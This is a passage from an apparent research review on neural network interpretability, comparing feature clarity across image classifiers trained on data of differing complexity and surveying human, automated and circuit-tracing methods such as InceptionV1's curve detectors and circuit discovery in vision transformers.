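Below that level, the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised particular arrangements of coloured pixels. Above it, the game follows a few simple rules, and the later features seemed to be mixtures of object combinations that nobody could decipher. This fits the hypothesis well, but the hypothesis came from these observations, so they can't count as a separate test. The network's design also mattered. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object features in one layer, whereas they had previously been spread out and mixed with less readable ones.

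Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, feature visualisation produced only featureless clouds of colour, although it works well on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Hilton and colleagues tried shifting the image during the search, penalising extreme colours and changing the search objective, but none of these made a noticeable difference. Nor did retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects, or on frames with added noise.

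They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. A few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to identify a coin, because nothing else in the game has that arrangement. A detector built on such a shortcut works on game frames but behaves unpredictably on other images, and feature visualisation searches all possible images. In one frame, ten combinations of feature and screen position accounted for more than 80 percent of the total effect on the value estimate, as one would expect if the network responded only to small details.

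Adding randomly generated objects increased low-level diversity without making the low-level features any clearer, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues suggest judging diversity relative to what the task requires. If a shortcut still works on the more varied images, training won't push the network to stop using it.

### From CoinRun to MNIST

Hilton and colleagues didn't train any models on digits, so applying their hypothesis to MNIST is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a network that can classify most digits by weighting individual pixels can learn many different shortcuts.

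Networks seem to rely on shortcuts when the data contains them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which is enough to predict the label. A network trained on them relies entirely on the digit. The thesis's remedy is to train a network, find the main directions in its weights, and train again while blocking those directions, which forces the network to find other features. This worked in a case of extreme preference for the simple feature. The result suggests that the missing features were learnable but ordinary training didn't require them.

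Fixed positions in the data may also make features harder to interpret. In CoinRun, two small squares in the top left corner show the character's speed, and coins never appear in the left half of the screen. One feature responded both to coins and to a white speed square. Because the two never occur in the same place, the network can detect both with one feature without confusing them. MNIST digits are centred, so a network trained on them could also use one feature to detect different things in different places. Pearce and colleagues expected something similar for their bilinear networks if each digit occupied only a quarter of the image.

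However, an important weakness of the comparison with CoinRun is that the experiment changed how many levels the network saw, but all of the levels had the same walls, coins and enemies. It tested whether more examples from one source lead to more readable features, not whether photographs lead to more readable features than digits. MNIST contains many people's handwriting, so it might well count as diverse at the level of pen strokes.

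Some results on digits also look better than one would expect from the CoinRun comparison. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualisation on Casper's MNIST network and got recognisable pictures of a 1, although the rule that network had learned was itself based on a picture of a 1. Adding noise made the weights of the bilinear networks much clearer, but it did not improve feature visualisation in CoinRun.

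### Same network, different data

A better test would train one architecture on simple and on complex data and compare the features. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They trained four convolutional networks on photographs from 26 ImageNet classes, half of them animals and half objects. In one version the network named the class, and in the other it only distinguished animals from objects. Both versions used the same photographs, so only the difficulty of the task changed.

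They scored the neurons of the last hidden layer automatically. For each neuron, they collected the 50 images that activated it most and measured how similar the images were using DINOv2, a large image model. "Clarity" is high if a neuron's images all resemble each other. "Polysemanticity" is high if they fall into groups with different content, and "redundancy" is high if many neurons have close counterparts in the same layer. In the table, the first number is for two labels and the second for 26.

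| Network | Clarity (%) | Polysemanticity (%) | Redundancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 37.4 → 44.3 | 85.3 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 83.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8 → 44.3 | 87.1 → 89.2 | 93.8 → 88.3 |
| VGG-13 | 35.1 → 42.2 | 85.3 → 83.1 | 82.2 → 81.5 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 33.5 → 35.0 | 82.7 → 84.6 | 83.8 → 78.9 |

The harder task produced clearer and less redundant neurons in all four networks, as Dreyer and colleagues had expected. But polysemanticity rose in three of them, so the neurons didn't become more interpretable in every respect.

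Part of the gain in clarity may also come from how clarity is measured, because the score depends on how alike a neuron's top images are. A neuron just before the output of a 26-class network can specialise in flamingos, which look alike in pictures. In a network that only has to recognise animals, a neuron that responds equally to flamingos, huskies and jellyfish has a simple meaning, "animal", but gets a low clarity score because its images have little in common. In user studies on other ImageNet networks, the automatic scores agreed well with people's judgements, with correlations above 0.74, but people who see only a neuron's top images could also mistake an "animal" neuron for an unclear one.

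In the same experiments, more varied images alone did not consistently raise clarity. Randomly cropping and mirroring the photographs during training raised the clarity of one network from 34.3 to 41.8 percent and left the other three about the same or slightly lower. Adding a penalty on neuron activity to the training objective had a larger effect, raising clarity by 9 to 15 percentage points. In three of the four networks, this gain was larger than the gain from the harder task.

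*Network Dissection* (2017) varied both the images and the labels by training the AlexNet architecture once on ImageNet and once on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. It then looked for neurons that match labelled concepts such as objects and textures. The network trained on scenes had detectors for more distinct concepts, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found the same in several other architectures. Places205 has far fewer classes than ImageNet, so a larger number of classes can't explain the difference. Recognising a kitchen probably requires detecting a stove and a sink, while recognising one object may not require detecting any others. When AlexNet was trained on tasks that need no human labels, it developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

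Both of these datasets are complex, so comparing them gives little evidence about MNIST. *AND* (2024) applied a similar analysis to networks that classify sounds and found the opposite pattern with a simple dataset. Neurons were easier to explain with GTZAN, a set of music clips in only ten genres, and at one setting of the method no more than 20 percent counted as uninterpretable. However, the researchers used GTZAN both to train the networks and to test what the neurons respond to, so the neurons may have seemed clearer simply because the test included fewer kinds of sound.

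There is also a theoretical reason to expect complex data to make neurons harder to interpret. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a toy network should divide a limited number of dimensions among its features. The most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important are left out. Sharing becomes more common when features are sparse or when their values are usually small but occasionally extreme. Photographs contain many things that appear only rarely, so by this argument a photograph classifier should mix more features than a digit classifier does. That would fit the higher polysemanticity scores for the 26-class networks. More varied data may thus make features more general while also giving the network more features to represent.

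### What a network does with spare capacity

An easy task can also leave a network with more capacity than it needs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined how this affects explanations, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit above a minimum sparsity. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and learned between one and six logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations per gate fell as networks learned more gates, up to about four. With a single gate, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

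The researchers also trained a larger network to tell MNIST 0s from 1s. Its last layers, with three neurons each and one output, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their behaviour. There was no harder dataset for comparison, so this doesn't show that using MNIST caused the large number of circuits. But the experiments with logic gates suggest that an easy task makes it harder to settle on one explanation, even if each explanation is readable.

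*Superposition as Lossy Compression* takes a different approach and counts how many features a layer holds. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and calculate each feature's share *p* of the total activity. With *N* neurons in the layer, they define

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, *F* = *e*ᴴ, ψ = *F*/*N*.

*H* is the entropy of the shares, *F* is the number of "effective features", and ψ is the number of effective features per neuron. Suppose three features have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. Then *H* = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 4 ≈ 1.04 and *F* ≈ 2.83, slightly less than 3 because the shares are unequal. If the layer has two neurons, ψ ≈ 1.41. Features have to overlap whenever ψ is above 1.

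On toy networks whose true features were known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct values. The image experiments compared *F* in adversarially trained networks with *F* in the same networks trained normally. They don't include a ψ for each dataset, so they can't show whether digits or photographs lead to more superposition.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32 neurons, and generally increased it in those with 128 to 512. Across the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the number could double when networks had to distinguish two classes and fall by up to 60 percent when they had to distinguish ten. The Fashion-MNIST results leaned further towards a reduction. On CIFAR-10, the effect on a ResNet-18 also depended on width. At a quarter of the normal width the overall number hardly changed, and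 at double width it grew enormously. At normal width the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

A wide network trained on an easy task, such as a 512-neuron digit classifier, can apparently hold more features than the task requires. This might help explain why the classifier is hard to interpret, but only if ordinary training also produces these extra features, which these experiments didn't test.

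More effective features aren't necessarily less readable, either. ψ depends on how evenly activity is spread over the features, and a layer with 1,000 nameable features can have an *F* of only 50 if most of them are rarely active. The value also changes with the autoencoder's settings, so comparisons mean little unless the settings are the same. A layer can even have fewer effective features while its individual neurons become harder to interpret. In networks trained on a simple logical task, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, but Simon Marshall and Jan Kirchner had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some of them are switched off.

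## Are the features of larger image networks easier or harder to interpret?

Olah looked at the neurons in InceptionV1 and AlexNet and judged InceptionV1 to be clearer. Other researchers have tried to measure how interpretable networks are, and their results conflict. They all studied networks trained on photographs, so their scores are better evidence about the effects of a network's size and design than about the effects of simpler data.

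### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

The first systematic comparison was *Network Dissection* in 2017. It used a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the researchers marked the places where its output was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared these places with the pixels of every labelled concept:

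overlap = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them,

with both counts added up over the whole collection. Suppose a neuron's strongest responses cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 4,000, and 500 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 500 ÷ 4,500, or 11 percent. Anything above 4 percent was enough for the neuron to count as a detector.

ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (the competition name of InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Olah would expect GoogLeNet to rank above AlexNet, but the full ranking doesn't follow size. VGG has by far the most parameters of the four, and AlexNet has many more than GoogLeNet. Counting detectors also favours layers with many neurons, and GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer has 1,024 neurons, compared with 256 in AlexNet's.

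This method scores neurons against a list of concepts, so it gives no score to a neuron with a clear meaning that isn't on the list, and it can pass a polysemantic neuron because one of its meanings is.

The researchers also replaced the neurons with other directions in the same layer. The closer these directions were to random, the fewer concepts they matched. Neurons are therefore better candidates for a network's parts than random directions, though a sparse autoencoder might still find better ones.

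### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures interpretability by testing people instead of using a list of concepts. Each participant saw nine images that activate a neuron most and nine that activate it least, and chose which of two new images activates it strongly. A neuron's score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50 percent.

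The study covered 767 neurons from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million parameters. People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and they did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of neurons to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller effect of network size.

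Training on more data didn't raise average interpretability either. One ResNet-50 was trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions, on 400 million web images. Its neurons were about as interpretable overall as those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. However, in both CLIP networks the later layers were clearly more interpretable than the earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. This only partly fits Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis. More varied images might well lead to clearer high-level features, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why the early layers would get worse.

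A score of 80 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the two test images came from the extremes of a neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile. Performance dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the explanation consisted of artificial images made by feature visualisation. People could match a neuron's top images to each other without knowing how it responds to other images.

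### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed a computed index of interpretability and checked it against human choices.

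The 2024 program compares images using DreamSim, a measure of similarity fitted to human judgements. For each test image *q*, it calculates

*m*(*q*) = average similarity to the nine top images − average similarity to the nine bottom images.

If *q*₊ is the right answer and *q*₋ the wrong one, the predicted chance of choosing correctly is

*p* = σ(α(*m*(*q*₊) − *m*(*q*₋))),

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is a constant that makes the scores match people's. The neuron's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of test images.

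The computed scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones, and noise in the human scores limits the correlation to about 0.82. In a harder check, 236 new participants looked at the neurons in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that the program rated easiest and hardest to interpret, and found the first group easy and the second hard.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel ran the program on more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable neurons, and the same relation appeared within networks as they trained. Accuracy isn't the same as size, but this is the opposite of Olah's diagram, which suggests that stronger models have clearer concepts when they are below human level.

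Dreyer and colleagues got a different result using a clarity score that also relies on the similarity of a neuron's top images. When they compared widely used networks, vision transformers usually scored low, but so did the smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. In their training experiments, Dreyer and colleagues scored only the last hidden layer, while the 2024 averages cover neurons throughout each network. The CLIP results suggest that early and late layers can change in opposite directions.

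### A flaw in the two-choice test

A participant can pass the two-choice test without understanding the neuron. If the nine bottom images and one of the test images all show corn, the participant can choose the other test image without knowing what the neuron detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for two of the networks from the 2023 study.

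They kept the bottom images but replaced the top ones with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Participants could learn almost nothing from these about what the neuron detects, so they should have scored 50 percent.

| Network | Score in 2023 | Score with uninformative images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

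ResNet-50 scored 3 points higher than ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline, by 26 points compared with 23. This reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. If each gain is instead divided by the points available above the baseline, the two networks are about equal, with ResNet-50 gaining 58 percent of 40 points and ViT-B/32 gaining 57 percent of 46. On either calculation, the original 3-point gap is not evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret.

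Colin and colleagues ran this control on only two of the nine networks. Nobody knows the baseline for GoogLeNet, so its first place in the 2023 study is uncertain too. The automated score may have the same problem, because its formula uses similarity to the bottom images in the same way.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that participants could not pass by eliminating a wrong answer. They also switched from testing single neurons to testing features found by sparse autoencoders, training one on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. They chose the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave between 545 and 1,305 features per network. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activates it, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing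 where in each photograph it is active.

In the first test, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Let *p* be the share of the photograph where the feature is no more active than at the click, and let *p*ₘ be the same share for a spot with average activity. The score is

½ × *p*/*p*ₘ if *p* is below *p*ₘ,
½ + ½ × (*p* − *p*ₘ)/(1 − *p*ₘ) otherwise.

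For example, if average activity is at the 70th percentile and someone clicks on a spot at the 85th, the score is 0.75, or 75 on a scale of 100. A click on a spot with average activity always scores 50, whether the feature covers a small patch or half the photograph.

In the second test, people described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model measured how well each description fit the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active ("plausibility"). Descriptions of the wrong feature scored about 0.19, and descriptions of the right feature scored up to 0.35. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were ("agreement").

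The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from very large image collections, either with captions (CLIP and SigLIP) or without them (DINOv2 and DINOv3).

| Network | Locating the feature | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
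| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The only direct comparison of size is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which share a design and a type of training, though ViT-B has about four times as many parameters. People scored 5.7 points higher at locating ViT-B's features and agreed more on what those features were. Their descriptions were equally plausible for both networks. The advantage in locating features remained when Colin and colleagues kept only features that a second autoencoder also found, and when they computed the heatmaps with another method. This is modest evidence that a larger network can have clearer features, but it comes from a single pair, and all the other networks in the study are about the size of ViT-B.

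All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B on all three measures of interpretability. Colin and colleagues suggest that very general training may produce features that work well but don't correspond to anything people readily recognise. They selected features by their importance for naming ImageNet classes, which may also have favoured networks trained on class labels.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's performance doesn't predict how interpretable it is. However, they compared only six networks, and with so few, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to count as significant. The three interpretability measures all correlated negatively, between −0.48 and −0.77, with accuracy at classifying photographs and at dividing them into regions. These results don't rule out the negative relation that the automated score showed across 835 networks.

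Networks whose features were concentrated in small regions of the image tended to be more interpretable. This concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the measure for locating features and 0.99 with the measure for plausibility. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. But Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relation among individual neurons in 2023 and found no reliable one, so the pattern may hold between networks without holding between the neurons of one network.

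The new tests also have gaps. A person could score well on the first one by clicking on the most prominent object, and Colin and colleagues report no control with uninformative explanations like the one they ran on the older test. The autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B also captured only about 71 percent of the variation in the layer's activity. The rest went untested and could be the least interpretable part.

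People rated themselves most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what they were. This is a reason to be cautious about informal rankings such as Olah's.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed much of the evidence that image networks mix unrelated features. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped present that evidence in *Zoom In*. In the best-known case, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing a car there. The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars apparently detects a V shape found in both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word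 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original network, while 99 to 100 percent were in the improved one. If other people judge the neurons the same way, the original network's design caused most of the difficulty in interpreting that layer.

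Cammarata also trained versions of the improved design across a 300-fold range of sizes, the widest comparison so far, and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. By Cammarata's account, a small network uses broader concepts when it lacks room for specific ones, which contradicts the idea that it must fall back on confused mixtures.

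The small versions would probably score lower on measures based on image similarity, because these measures give a general car neuron a low score, just as Dreyer and colleagues' clarity score does for a general "animal" neuron. How clear small networks look may therefore depend partly on the measure.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a researcher's own reading of neurons is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A good check on any of these scores would be to measure how much lower it is for an untrained network of the same design.

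In the essay's most widely reported figure, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes language model neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

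In related work at Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a language model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

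These percentages don't apply to image networks, because the language models are far larger and their neurons are structured differently, with a gate that multiplies the output and lets it be negative as well as positive. But the method of Shone and Dunlap draws attention to what a feature contributes once it is active, which none of the scores for image networks described here measure. Those scores all measure whether people or programs can tell what activates the feature. A neuron that looks polysemantic by its top images might have a single effect on later layers.

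Critics think Cammarata is too optimistic. The same news report quotes Jacob Hilton, who studied CoinRun and now works at ARC, as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's objection and Cammarata's estimate could both be right if most neurons are easy to label but the labels explain little of what the model does.

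### Smaller networks and whole circuits

None of these studies measured the interpretability of a network trained on MNIST. GoogLeNet, the smallest network in the 2023 human tests, is far larger than the 512-neuron digit classifier, and ViT-S is larger still. Cammarata's smallest versions may come closer in size, but they were trained on photographs. Even if interpretability does fall as networks grow from 7 million to 89 million parameters, that wouldn't show that it keeps rising as they shrink from 7 million to a few hundred thousand.

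The existing tests would also need changes before they could score digit networks. DreamSim and CLIP learned from photographs, so their similarity scores may mean little for pen strokes. If a hidden neuron's top images are nine 4s, participants will probably describe it as a detector for 4s, even if it responds only to the crossbar.

A high score also gives little information about how many features take part in a given answer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured this in 23 language models by keeping only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) and allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5 percent compared with 37.9 percent), but about twenty times as many neurons in total. Even if each neuron in a larger network were easier to describe,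 explaining a single answer could involve far more of them.

None of the scores for image networks tests the connections between features, so a network could score well on all of them even if no one had decomposed any of its circuits.

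## Which circuits have been traced in large image classifiers?

The best-understood circuit in a large image classifier detects curves. It lies in the early layers of InceptionV1, and researchers understand it well enough to have written a version of its weights by hand. This work appeared in Distill in 2020 and early 2021, in a series that Olah and colleagues opened with *Zoom In*. More recent work on circuits in image networks relies on programs that search for the connections a network needs to recognise a given class. These programs can handle much larger networks and trace a path from the input image to the predicted class, but researchers learn far less from them about each step.

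### Ten neurons that detect curves

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that each respond to curves facing a particular way. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them as a test case because researchers disagreed about whether neurons in vision models have meanings at all. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which most people agree networks detect. A computer can easily draw curves, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that one can follow every connection back to the input.

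Neuron 379, the one the researchers studied most closely, appears to detect curves. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so those images alone could not rule out a clock detector. The researchers therefore checked which earlier neurons caused the response, multiplying each one's output by its weight to get its exact contribution to the total before ReLU. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures. Feature visualisation also produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed the search towards varied images.

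Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, into matching curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels agreed well with the neuron's activity. Some images in the no-curve group turned out to contain faint curves, which were hard to spot because looking at hundreds of curves causes afterimages.

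The neuron's weak responses are harder to interpret. It is active in 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and most of these weak responses are not to clear curves. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, matching and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's total output. They attribute the other 45 percent to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible given the faint curves Cammarata missed, but it is a large share to attribute to error.

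Experiments with controlled images gave clearer results. As the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded and the next one's grew, so together the ten cover nearly all directions. Neurons that respond to two directions help fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found more curve detectors with sparse autoencoders. Some computer-drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. But the detectors are fragile, because barely visible changes in a curve's angle or bend could shift the response by several standard deviations.

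Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week on these neurons, but it took them months. They say they understood the basics at first glance, so most of that time went into checking whether the label was correct and filling in details.

### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network computes these responses. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, the earliest neurons detect edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors in 3b.

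At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape the network is building. For example, a detector for an arch, like the top of a circle, has positive weights for a line rising to the right on its left side, a horizontal line at the top and a line falling to the right on its right side. The early curve detectors in the layer before 3b still respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, unlike those in 3b.

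Olah tested this account by writing a small program that set the weights of a new network, without looking at InceptionV1's weights. The program covered hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, about an eighth as many as the 512-neuron digit classifier. The new network's neurons respond much like the originals to computer-drawn curves of many sizes and angles, but according to Shah, they are less robust than the originals to colours and textures.

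A stricter test is to replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, Neel Nanda reports that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he gives no figure. He also asks how much performance could be recovered, for example by adding colour, and how the explanation would fare under causal scrubbing, the test that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on their MNIST network. So the experiment shows that Olah understood the main algorithm, but it is less clear how much of the original neurons' behaviour on photographs that algorithm covers.

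Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a label for each neuron. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls the ability to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". Writing them requires knowing what every group of weights is for, and a mistaken account would probably produce neurons that don't detect curves.

### One detector explains its copies

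People can explain 50,000 parameters partly because many of them repeat. The ten curve detectors perform roughly the same computation at different angles, and so do many of the line detectors that feed them. Researchers call this equivariance.

Suppose a layer has line detectors at ten evenly spaced angles, and the next has curve detectors at the same ten angles. Each pair of line and curve detectors has its own small grid of weights, which makes 100 grids. If turning both detectors by the same amount only turns the grid between them, then grids with the same difference in angle are rotated copies of each other. There are ten such differences, so only ten grids need an explanation. Shah and Olah both estimate that symmetry cuts the number of parameters to explain by a factor of up to about 50, which would reduce the curve circuit to the equivalent of around 1,000 parameters.

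InceptionV1 also has separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, which mirror each other, so someone who understands one can largely work out the other. Such symmetries are easiest to find in early layers, where they involve rotation, reflection or colour. Nanda expects any symmetries in late layers to be more conceptual and therefore harder to find.

The same tools also worked on a feature that nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other has little. Researchers found these neurons by examining the network, whereas they might have guessed in advance that an image classifier would detect curves.

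These circuits cover only a small part of InceptionV1. The curve circuit was the largest that anyone had reverse-engineered by 2021, and it has about 0.75 percent of the network's 6.6 million parameters. Olah estimated that people had reverse-engineered about 30 percent of InceptionV1, but he was counting neurons, not parameters. The first five layers have 1,056 of the roughly 10,000 neurons, so most of that 30 percent must lie in later layers, where nobody had written a comparable circuit by hand. Olah considered scale the main weakness of the approach.

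### Searching for a circuit automatically

A program can search for a circuit without anyone first working out what the neurons represent. It treats the network as a graph of parts and connections, then removes those that make little difference to a chosen output. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* is an early example for image classifiers. In the median case, its method could remove 95 percent of the connections while keeping 85 percent of the original score for a category.

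Conmy and colleagues developed an influential version for language models in 2023. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted it to vision transformers as Vi-CD. They tested it on ViT-B, trained on ImageNet, and on an OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP with a similar design.

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture. In ViT-B, each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between patches, and one MLP, which processes each patch separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the lists instead of replacing them. The input to any part is therefore a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts, and researchers can change one contribution without changing the others. Żukowska and colleagues treat each contribution as an edge. To limit the number of edges, they give all heads in a layer a shared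 input, which leaves about 2,000 edges in ViT-B.

To find the circuit for zebras, Vi-CD starts with 128 zebra photographs that the model classifies correctly. Each one has an altered copy, in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. If *x* is the original, *x*′ the altered copy and *r*ᵤ(*x*) the contribution of part *u*, then a later part *v* receives

input to *v* = Σ *r*ᵤ(*x*) over the edges kept + Σ *r*ᵤ(*x*′) over the edges removed.

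The program tests the edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with the one from the altered picture and measures how much the score for "zebra" changes. If the change is below a threshold, the program keeps the replacement. Otherwise, it restores the original value. The restored edges form the circuit.

Using an altered picture avoids the problem that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had with setting neurons to zero. But it limits what the circuit can show, because the altered copy has the same background as the original. The program can therefore remove an edge that carries only background information without changing anything. If a classifier recognises a fish partly by the fisherman's fingers, the circuit for that fish could leave out the fingers even though they affect the answer.

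In ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits with fewer than 10 percent of the edges, or at most about 200, that were almost perfectly accurate on their target class. The best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients instead of testing each one, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, where the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers.

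These accuracy figures come only from pictures of the target class, so they don't show whether a zebra circuit also classifies horses as zebras. As a partial check, Żukowska and colleagues combined the circuits for two classes and found that the combined circuit could distinguish the two without further training.

### Changing the answer by changing the circuit

Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks. If someone writes "orange" on a picture of something else, the model often classifies the picture as an orange. They compared pictures with and without text to find the circuit that produces this effect. For each part of the circuit, they calculated the average direction in which the text changes its output, then subtracted that direction when the model processed new pictures.

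| Text added | Attack succeeds | Correct on pictures with text | Correct on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

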